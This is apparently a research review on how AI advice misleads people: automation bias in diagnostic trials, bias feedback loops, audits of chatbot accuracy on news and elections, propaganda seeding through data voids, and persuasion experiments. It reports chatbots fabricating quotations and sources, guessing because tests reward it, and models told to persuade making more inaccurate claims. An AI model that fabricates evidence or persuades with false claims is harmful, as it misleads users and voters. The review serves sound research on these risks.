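*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the randomised trial mentioned earlier, in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. The trial ran in mid-2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half got recommendations without errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

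Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. Doctors given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

This average covers all six cases, three of which had correct advice in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. A model that was wrong in 5% of cases, instead of half, would then lower the average score by about 1.4 points. The loss could be larger if doctors checked a more reliable model less carefully.

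The comparison group received good advice, so the 14-point difference includes both the loss of that help and any harm from the wrong advice. Adding a third group without ChatGPT would have made it possible to measure the two effects separately.

The trial also didn't test biased advice, which would require errors that consistently affect one disease or one kind of patient. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, used a design that could be adapted for such a test. They showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman, and asked them to reconsider their decisions after reading GPT-4's advice. The doctors became more accurate with both patients. A researcher could use the same videos with recommendations that understate the risk for one of the patients.

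Doctors also need protection from mistakes that a model makes without being prompted to make them. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes with 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. Each doctor diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first from the admission notes, then after seeing ten suggested diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning. On 158 past records, a preview version of the model had included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions 70% of the time.

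The suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of doctors who had recently finished their residency and of doctors from other specialties. With them, these doctors' scores no longer differed significantly from those of the blood specialists, who gained little. Seeing the model's reasoning added no measurable benefit beyond the list. No control group reread the notes without the suggestions, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look.

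When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the odds that a doctor's answer would fail to improve were about 46 times higher. Yu and colleagues call such lists biased, though the lists were simply incorrect. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 6 to 5,868, so the effect is probably large, but its size is extremely uncertain. The researchers grouped doctors whose answers stayed the same with those whose answers got worse, so the result shows that wrong suggestions removed the benefit, but not how often they turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one. Doctors rated the wrong lists as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so their ratings don't show whether they had noticed the problem in time.

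### What experience protects against

In an earlier mammography experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists with varying levels of experience rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers planted wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 images. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

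When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got fewer than half of those images right. All the radiologists saw suggestions on every image, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done alone. The images with wrong suggestions might also have been harder.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals with an unaided baseline. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice. Right advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which must refer to odds unless participants were almost always wrong without it. For example, if 60% of unaided decisions were right, ten times the odds would raise that to about 94%. The review also notes that trainees and non-specialists agree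 with wrong output more often than specialists do.

In other tasks, experience did not clearly protect people from biased advice. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people who had hired staff before were less influenced by it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) describe an experiment by Adam and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts. People who made the same decisions without advice showed no bias.

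One explanation is that experience helps when people have evidence to check the advice against. A skilled radiologist can see that an image doesn't fit the suggestion, but a skilled recruiter comparing two equally good CVs finds nothing in them that contradicts the recommendation. The trial in Pakistan suggests that training in AI is no substitute for such evidence, although the trial can't show how much worse the doctors would have done without the training.

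### Errors that outlast the advice

Biased advice could do more damage if people learned its errors and kept making them without it. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants learned to diagnose it from tissue images by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. Some then worked with a fictitious AI that labelled each sample as positive or negative. In the first two experiments, the AI was right on 50 of 60 samples. The ten it got wrong all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

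In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI misclassified 2.2 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people, each had a second phase in which some participants lost or gained the AI's help. These are the error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong:

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
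|---|---|---|---|
| Second | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. Practising alone first did not prevent these errors. As the last row shows, people who had judged these samples well began to make errors once the AI advised them. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so knowing that a system is sometimes wrong isn't enough to avoid its errors.

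Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start examining the samples carefully again, or that they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The second explanation fits the third experiment better, because the error rate barely fell. The researchers also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the instructions didn't cover. People who had worked with the AI classified 3.7 of them on average in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who hadn't yet used it.

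Learning from the AI may have been reasonable in this task, because participants had no prior knowledge of the disease and a system that is usually right could be detecting a pattern that the simple rule misses. A doctor who has studied a real disease for years has more reason to trust their own judgement. The second phase also followed the first directly, so the experiments show that the errors last for minutes but don't test whether they last for months.

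Longer use of AI may cause a different problem, the loss of skill. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so differences between the patients or other changes could explain some of the decline.

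### How a small bias can grow

People's errors can also enter a model's training data, and the model can pass them on to other people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias through these steps in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using an image-recognition model instead of a language model.

1. People judge. Fifty participants saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time.
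2. A model learns. The researchers trained the model on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, again half sad and half happy. It answered "sad" 65% of the time, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15.
3. The model advises other people. Fifty new participants first worked alone and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers were "sad" 51% of the time in the first of six blocks and 61% in the last.

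The figures in the third step cover only the answers people gave before they saw the model's answer to the same set. Participants had therefore become more inclined to see sadness themselves, rather than just copying the model.

The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If the answers had nothing to do with the faces and 53% of them happened to be "sad", a model would match the most answers by always saying "sad". Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the model on random answers with a 3-point bias, and it answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same bias, the bias stayed at 3 points. The participants' answers were right 63% of the time, which put them between random and accurate.

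The researchers also replaced the model with people. Participants who had seen other people's answers said "sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. When another group received these people's answers as advice, its bias did not grow.

Participants were also more likely to follow advice when they thought it came from an AI. When they disagreed with an answer, they switched to it 11% of the time if they knew it came from a person, but 32% of the time if the researchers had labelled the same kind of human answer as an AI's. The second rate was about the same as for the real model. Participants who saw the mislabelled answers also became more biased in their own judgements over time, with "sad" responses rising from 49% to 55%. A model can therefore influence people partly because they expect an AI to be good at the task.

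Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their experiment went through the loop only once. They didn't train a second model on the answers from the third step, so it is unknown whether the bias would have kept growing. By the last block, the participants' bias was 11 points, still below the model's 15. Real training data also usually comes from many sources, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

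Glickman and Sharot found that people pick up bias from AI in other tasks. In one, 100 people chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Participants chose White men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% after. The rate hardly changed in a control group that saw abstract patterns. Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with slight changes and got the same result.

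In another task, people estimated the share of dots moving to the right. One algorithm overstated the share by about 25 points, and another was always accurate. The biased algorithm increased the bias in people's own estimates by about 2 points on average, while the accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both results held up in follow-up experiments with 50 people each, where the effects were more than twice as large. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had equally strong effects.

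### Better decisions on average, worse decisions for some

Medical trials confirm that AI advice can improve decisions. In the Swedish breast-cancer trial mentioned earlier, which had 105,934 participants, AI support also cut the image-reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), so the cancers it helped find were not offset by others it missed. Sánchez also reviews a trial of 685 patients in which AI support during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40% to 55%.

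Results are more mixed for language models that help with diagnosis than for systems that mark suspicious areas in images. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so doctors with access must have overlooked or rejected much good advice, the opposite mistake from automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that later trials found more benefit and suggests that training doctors to use AI may increase it.

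Advice can improve decisions on average and still harm a group for which it is less accurate. Suppose doctors see 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and correctly diagnose 80% of each group without help. A model is right for 95% of group A but only 60% of group B. With its advice, doctors get 92% of cases right when the model is right and 40% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to about 88%, but their accuracy for group B falls to about 71%.

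| | Right without advice | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (900 patients) | 720 | 805 |
| Group B (100 patients) | 80 | 71 |
| All patients | 800 | 876 |

For group B, the share of correct diagnoses is 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 71%. Overall, doctors make 76 more correct diagnoses with the model, but patients in group B would have been better off without it. If a trial reported only the overall result, readers would correctly conclude that the model helped on average, but they would not see the harm to group B.

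The same figures show how accurate the advice must be to help a group. If p is the share of that group's cases in which the model is right, advice improves on the unaided 80% only if

p × 0.92 + (1 − p) × 0.40 > 0.80,

which means p must exceed 77%. The threshold falls if doctors become better at rejecting wrong advice, and rises if they were already more accurate without help. This is one reason why a model can help junior doctors and add little for specialists.

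To detect such harm, researchers have to report results separately for each group and recruit enough people from the smaller ones. In the example, a random sample of 200 patients would include about 20 from group B, far too few to detect a drop from 80% to 71%.

### Human review as a safeguard

Many employers rely on a person to check an AI's recommendations. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Their experiment can be read as a test of this safeguard. For well-paid jobs, advice severely biased towards White applicants was 50 points away from an even split, and participants' decisions were still 40 points away. Human review removed only about a fifth of the severe bias and none of the moderate bias.

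Biased advice is hard to detect partly because a reviewer sees one decision at a time. If two applicants are equally good, choosing the White one is defensible, so the reviewer has no error to find. Reviewing individual decisions can catch the choice of a plainly unqualified applicant, but detecting a consistent preference among good applicants requires an audit that compares how often each group is chosen across hundreds of decisions.

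Reviewers are also not independent if they see the recommendation before forming a view. Asking them to decide first would show researchers and employers how often the advice changes a decision, but the advice can still influence them. Participants in the experiment with faces always answered first, yet they switched to the model's answer in a third of disagreements and grew more biased in their later judgements. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reviewers defer more when advice is hard to verify, so review is weakest where errors are hardest to find by other means.

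Adding a person can even make good advice less useful. epocrates describes an analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Working together improved results when the people were better than the model at the task, but worsened them when the model was better, as when GPT-4 scored 92% alone and doctors using it scored 76%. An employer or hospital that wants to know whether human review works should therefore compare the model's decisions, the reviewers' own decisions, and those they make together for each group of applicants or patients.

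## Measuring how often chatbots pass on false claims

In the medical experiments, researchers planted wrong advice to see who would follow it. To find out how often chatbots are wrong without such interference, they run accuracy audits, asking chatbots questions with known answers and counting the errors. Failure rates in recent audits of election answers alone range from 0% to 90%, largely because the audits use different questions and definitions of failure.

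### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A model that lacks an answer may invent one. When a BBC tester asked the AI search tool Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, it supplied quotations from the trade union and the city council that its sources did not contain. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reports this example. It cites an explanation from OpenAI researchers, who argue that tests of models reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Guessing would score worse on average than "I don't know" only if the test deducted more than a quarter of a point for a wrong answer.

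A model can also accept a false premise in the question. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. In a test for NPR, chatbots were asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all of them corrected the premise. But models sometimes reject true premises. When Finnish and Portuguese testers asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini told them this was a misconception, although two astronauts had spent nine months in orbit instead of the planned eight days. Audits should therefore include questions about real events, because a model that denies everything would get a perfect score on questions about false ones.

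Chatbots that search the web can pick up errors from the pages they find. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as evidence. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Reputable sources can also mislead a model. In June 2025, The Telegraph and other established outlets carried a false story about Chinese transport planes flying to Iran, and chatbots then repeated it as fact, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

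Sometimes a search finds little except propaganda because the topic has hardly any reliable coverage, which researchers call a data void. Reliable coverage may also exist but be closed to AI systems, as with the major Japanese newspapers. Many of the broadcasters in the EBU study normally block AI assistants from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to reliable news than usual.

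NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more often in Mandarin than in English. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models similarly wrote more favourably about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese.

### How to build an accuracy audit

Researchers first choose which questions to ask. The EBU and BBC started from popular search queries, so their questions resemble what people ask about the news. NewsGuard starts from false claims already circulating, which is a better way to study propaganda but makes chatbot errors much more likely.

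The measured failure rate also depends on how the prompts are worded. Audits may ask a neutral question about whether something happened or a leading one about why it happened. Some also imitate a user who wants help spreading the claim. Suppose a model repeats false claims in 10% of its answers to neutral questions, 20% of its answers to leading ones and 60% of the articles it writes on request. With equal numbers of each, its overall failure rate is 30%. Dropping the article requests would halve the same model's rate to 15%.

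Someone then has to judge the answers, many of which are partly right. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. In the sixth paragraph, the chatbot added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR checked whether each answer opened with a correction, analysed the claim accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that met all three criteria as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled.

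The treatment of refusals can even reverse a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The same results support three different headlines:

| Treatment of refusals | August 2024 | August 2025 | Change |
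|---|---|---|---|
| Not a failure (NewsGuard's method) | 18% | 35% | Nearly doubled |
| Left out of the count | 26% | 35% | Rose by a third |
| A failure | 49% | 35% | Fell by more than a quarter |

The middle figure for 2024 is 18 divided by the 69% of questions that the chatbots answered. The share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard's method suits a study of misinformation because a refusal doesn't mislead anyone. Counting refusals as failures makes more sense in a study of how useful chatbots are. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard blames the rise in false answers partly on web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about breaking news but also leads them to unreliable outlets.

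### Foreign propaganda in chatbots and search engines

The test that NPR and NewsGuard published in August 2026 is unusual because it compared chatbots with search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each claim. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots in mid-July and also entered them into four search engines.

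To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the claim at all. This measure is separate from the chatbots' debunking rate of about three-quarters. A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

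Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. But Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on at most 14 answers. Microsoft also stopped showing summaries for the failed queries after NPR shared them, so nobody can repeat that part of the test.

Six chatbots answering 30 questions about 15 claims give 180 answers, but these aren't independent, because chatbots that search the same web tend to fail on the same claims. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for a debunking rate of 75% would run from about 69% to 81%. If all the answers about a claim were right or wrong together, there would in effect be only 15 observations, and the interval would run from about 53% to 97%. The true uncertainty lies between these extremes. Adding claims would reduce it much faster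 than adding chatbots.

### Voting information before the midterms

A wrong deadline can keep people from voting even if it doesn't change their opinions. An audit by ISD found two chatbot answers that gave the wrong Election Day. In June 2026, its researchers asked six models 15 ordinary and five leading questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. They wrote reference answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible errors in the answers to the ordinary questions, and seven analysts did the final coding of those answers.

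GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 such questions, so the margin of error is about 5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6 for Gemini. These two models clearly did better than the other four, but the gap between them is too small to rank them. DeepSeek's model relied on information from past elections in 20% of its answers.

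In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers across all models fell from 71% to 55%, and the share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%. The models did better on the leading questions, which repeated false claims about topics such as voting machines and noncitizen voting. None endorsed such a claim more than 4% of the time. Journalists and officials have debunked these claims for years, whereas a new rule on mail ballots may appear on only a few official pages.

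States United's audit of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries had more favourable results. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, and none in a second round in early 2026. However, during the second round Google had begun to replace its summaries with bare lists of links. All 79 responses collected through an account with a history of election scepticism were such lists, as were many others. A list of links can't contain a false statement about a deadline, so part of the improvement came from Google making fewer claims. The second round also covered only three states, down from six in the first.

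For an audit, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news topics. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an early test in which election officials and other experts also found many errors. Meta's Llama 2, for example, produced the false claim that Californians could vote by text message.

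| Audit of election answers | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof News, 2024 | Most testers judged the answer inaccurate | About 50% |
| States United, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | A factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | A fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| ISD, June 2026 (English) | Inaccurate | 6% |
| ISD, June 2026 (English) | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
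| ISD, June 2026 (English) | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |

Forum AI found factual errors in 36% of answers and States United found none, a gap that differing definitions can't fully explain. States United asked basic questions, such as when the primary is, while Forum AI's audit covered politics more broadly. ISD chose states with recent or pending changes to their election rules, so its figures probably overstate the national error rate. It also asked each question only once per model and language, and accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps.

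### Partisan sites that pass for local news

An accurate answer can still rely on a source that hides its purpose. Political groups in the United States run "pink slime" sites, which look like independent local newspapers. NewsGuard analysts tested how often chatbots cite these sites, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, wrote questions about candidates and issues the sites had covered, and collected 168 answers from seven chatbots.

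The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. The citation rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24 answers) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24). The difference between these two is probably real, but with only 24 answers per chatbot, the order of those in between could easily be due to chance.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts note that the left-leaning sites publish far more, so a chatbot that picked relevant pages regardless of politics could produce the same imbalance. Even then, voters would get more material from left-leaning sites than from right-leaning ones.

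The analysts asked only about subjects that the sites had covered, which made citations likely. They also counted citations rather than false statements, and most answers that cited the sites cited other sources too. The figures therefore don't show that half of chatbots' political answers rely on disguised sources. Researchers could test whether the sites make the answers more slanted by removing them from the search results.

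### Answers to questions about the news

The EBU and BBC study is the largest of these audits with human judges. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions. Journalists evaluated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a problem of any size in 81%.

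The widely reported 45% is the share of answers with a significant fault of any kind, not the share with false claims. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant faults in 31% of answers, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini's overall fault rate was far higher than the others', at 76%, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing faults. The rate of significant inaccuracies was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants.

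The testers also began each question by asking the assistant to use their broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and the request may have led assistants to attribute claims to a broadcaster that had not made them. The journalists who rated the answers worked for the same broadcasters, which compete with AI assistants for readers, so an independent check of some of their ratings would have been useful.

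The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, and its own results from the two tests allow a rough comparison. Answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop of 14 points (95% interval about 6 to 22). Significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of about 13 points to a rise of 1, so accuracy may not have improved. The second test also had fewer questions about developing stories, which are harder for assistants.

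The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) says the organisation is looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026. Those results cover models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are a poor guide to chatbots' accuracy in late 2026.

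### Does the Pravda network seed chatbots with propaganda?

Concern about propaganda aimed at chatbots grew out of tests by NewsGuard. In 2024, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false stories from 167 websites posing as local news outlets. The sites were part of a network created by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported a similar rate, 33%, for false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to The Decoder, the network aims to flood the internet with disinformation for AI systems to pick up.

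Later that year, six of ten chatbots repeated an invented story from the network about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. By then, Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda sites directly and instead cited the network's posts on the Russian platform VK. Blocking a list of websites therefore doesn't keep their content out of a chatbot's answers.

These tests show that chatbots can repeat the network's claims, but not that they do so because the network publishes so many articles. NewsGuard picked claims that the network had already spread and didn't vary how much reliable coverage was available. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues offered a different explanation in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2025. In their small audit of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. They argued that chatbots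 refer to these sites because of data voids, which are subjects on which credible sites have published little.

If chatbots repeat propaganda because there is so much of it, more propaganda should cause more errors even on topics that reliable outlets cover well. If the cause is a lack of reliable coverage, a few good articles should prevent errors even while the propaganda stays online. Research by Morgan Wack supports the second prediction. According to NPR, his working paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

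But propaganda can still do harm where reliable coverage is missing. An invented event has no reliable coverage at first, because no reporter has had a reason to write about it. Whoever invents a story therefore also creates the data void. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, likewise describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information, although she works for NewsGuard. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often this happens and whether publishing thousands of articles works better than publishing a few.

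In the NPR test of July 2026, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates to ordinary search results, which gives little support to the idea that propagandists have found a special weakness in chatbots. But Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. These sources may have misled it, or it may have found them on topics where nothing better was available. The claims were up to seven months old and NewsGuard had already investigated them, so the test provides little evidence about how chatbots handle a falsehood in its first hours.

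A researcher could settle more of the dispute by controlling which pages a chatbot finds. For each of 50 invented events, the search results could contain 2 or 20 propaganda pages, with or without one reliable article. Comparing the four conditions would show how much the number of propaganda pages matters, how much the reliable article helps, and whether it still helps against 20 propaganda pages. This test would cover only web search. Measuring the effect of propaganda in the training data would require training models with and without it.

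### From test questions to real conversations

When NPR asked Google about its results, the company objected that the test queries were rare and didn't represent normal use. The objection is valid for the overall error rate, which depends on what people ask. Suppose that in 1,000 real conversations, 4 people ask about a planted falsehood, 96 about other news and 900 about recipes, code and everything else. If a chatbot misleads 25%, 20% and 2% of these groups, it misleads about 1, 19 and 18 people respectively, or 3.8% of all users. Planted falsehoods account for only one of these 38 people, even though they have the highest failure rate.

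Error rates also depend on whether a study counts claims or whole answers. NPR cites a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources failed to support about 1 in 9 claims in Google's AI summaries. States United cites a test commissioned by The New York Times in which 37% to 56% of answers had this fault, depending on the model. These results may not conflict. If each claim independently has a 1 in 9 chance of lacking support, an answer with four claims has a 1 − (8/9)⁴, or 38%, chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and an answer with seven has a 56% chance. A long conversation contains still more claims, so a rate per answer can understate how many users encounter an error.

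Real users also phrase questions in their own way, add details about themselves and ask follow-up questions. Tests that ask single questions, like ISD's, therefore don't measure the drift towards a user's views that Bisbee and colleagues found in longer conversations. But a user who doubts an answer can also ask for evidence and get a correction.

To estimate how often chatbots pass on false claims in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations, used with the users' consent, and people to check the claims in them. AI companies have records of these conversations. Outside researchers have to collect answers from volunteers, as the MIT team studying election answers does, and volunteers may ask different questions from other users. Even a good estimate would need to be broken down by topic, because a wrong date for an election harms the user much more than a wrong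 date in an answer about a film.

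## Testing whether people believe and repeat a model's false claims

An accuracy audit measures how often a chatbot makes false claims, but not whether anyone believes them. To find that out, researchers ask people what they believe, or what they would post online, before and after they talk to a model. In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the model to persuade people, so the results show how much a model can influence beliefs, not how much it usually does.

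### Why models persuade

Models seem to persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political positions with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

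The researchers told each model which side to argue for and randomly gave it one of eight instructions on how to argue, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. The instruction to present facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

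The instructions that made the model most persuasive also raised information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers compared averages for the eight instructions rather than individual conversations, because a doubtful user may both ask for more evidence and be harder to persuade. Randomly assigning the instructions avoids this problem, but an instruction to present facts may also change a model's tone or structure. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomisation identifies the effect of assigning people to a kind of conversation, but that attributing the effect to a particular part of the content requires further assumptions.

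Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to each person, a commonly feared use of AI, made models only slightly more persuasive. They gave some models the participant's opinion and reasons and, in later experiments, details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an estimated effect of 8.5 points without tailoring. If the same facts persuade most people, a model gains little by choosing different ones for each person.

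A month later, the researchers asked some participants for their opinions again and found that 36% to 42% of the shift caused by GPT-4o remained. The immediate shift was about 9 points, so 3 to 4 points would have lasted.

### Whether falsehoods make a model more persuasive

A model with web search checked the models' claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate. But the models tended to be less accurate where they were more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to present facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, so the number of accurate claims rose from at most 8 to roughly 16, and the number of inaccurate claims rose from at most 2 to roughly 10.

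The inaccurate claims could be what persuades people, since a model that invents evidence can invent exactly what would support its argument. Or they could be a by-product, if people are persuaded by the number of claims and a model that has to produce many gets more of them wrong. Replacing true claims with false ones, while keeping the total number the same, should make a conversation more persuasive only if the falsehoods are the cause.

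Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of this across their experimental conditions. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. However, this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. When the researchers trained models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points, but persuasiveness did not measurably change. The evidence favours the by-product explanation but does not settle the matter.

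False claims can do harm even as a by-product, because people who talk to a persuasive model hear more of them and may remember and repeat them. These experiments don't show how often that happens, because they measured opinions about policies rather than belief in the claims.

### Newer models against human persuaders

Some of the same researchers later ran four experiments with 6,923 people to compare newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled humans (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

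The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which put it level with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also made people wait longer and read less, so the drop in claims may not explain the whole drop in effect.

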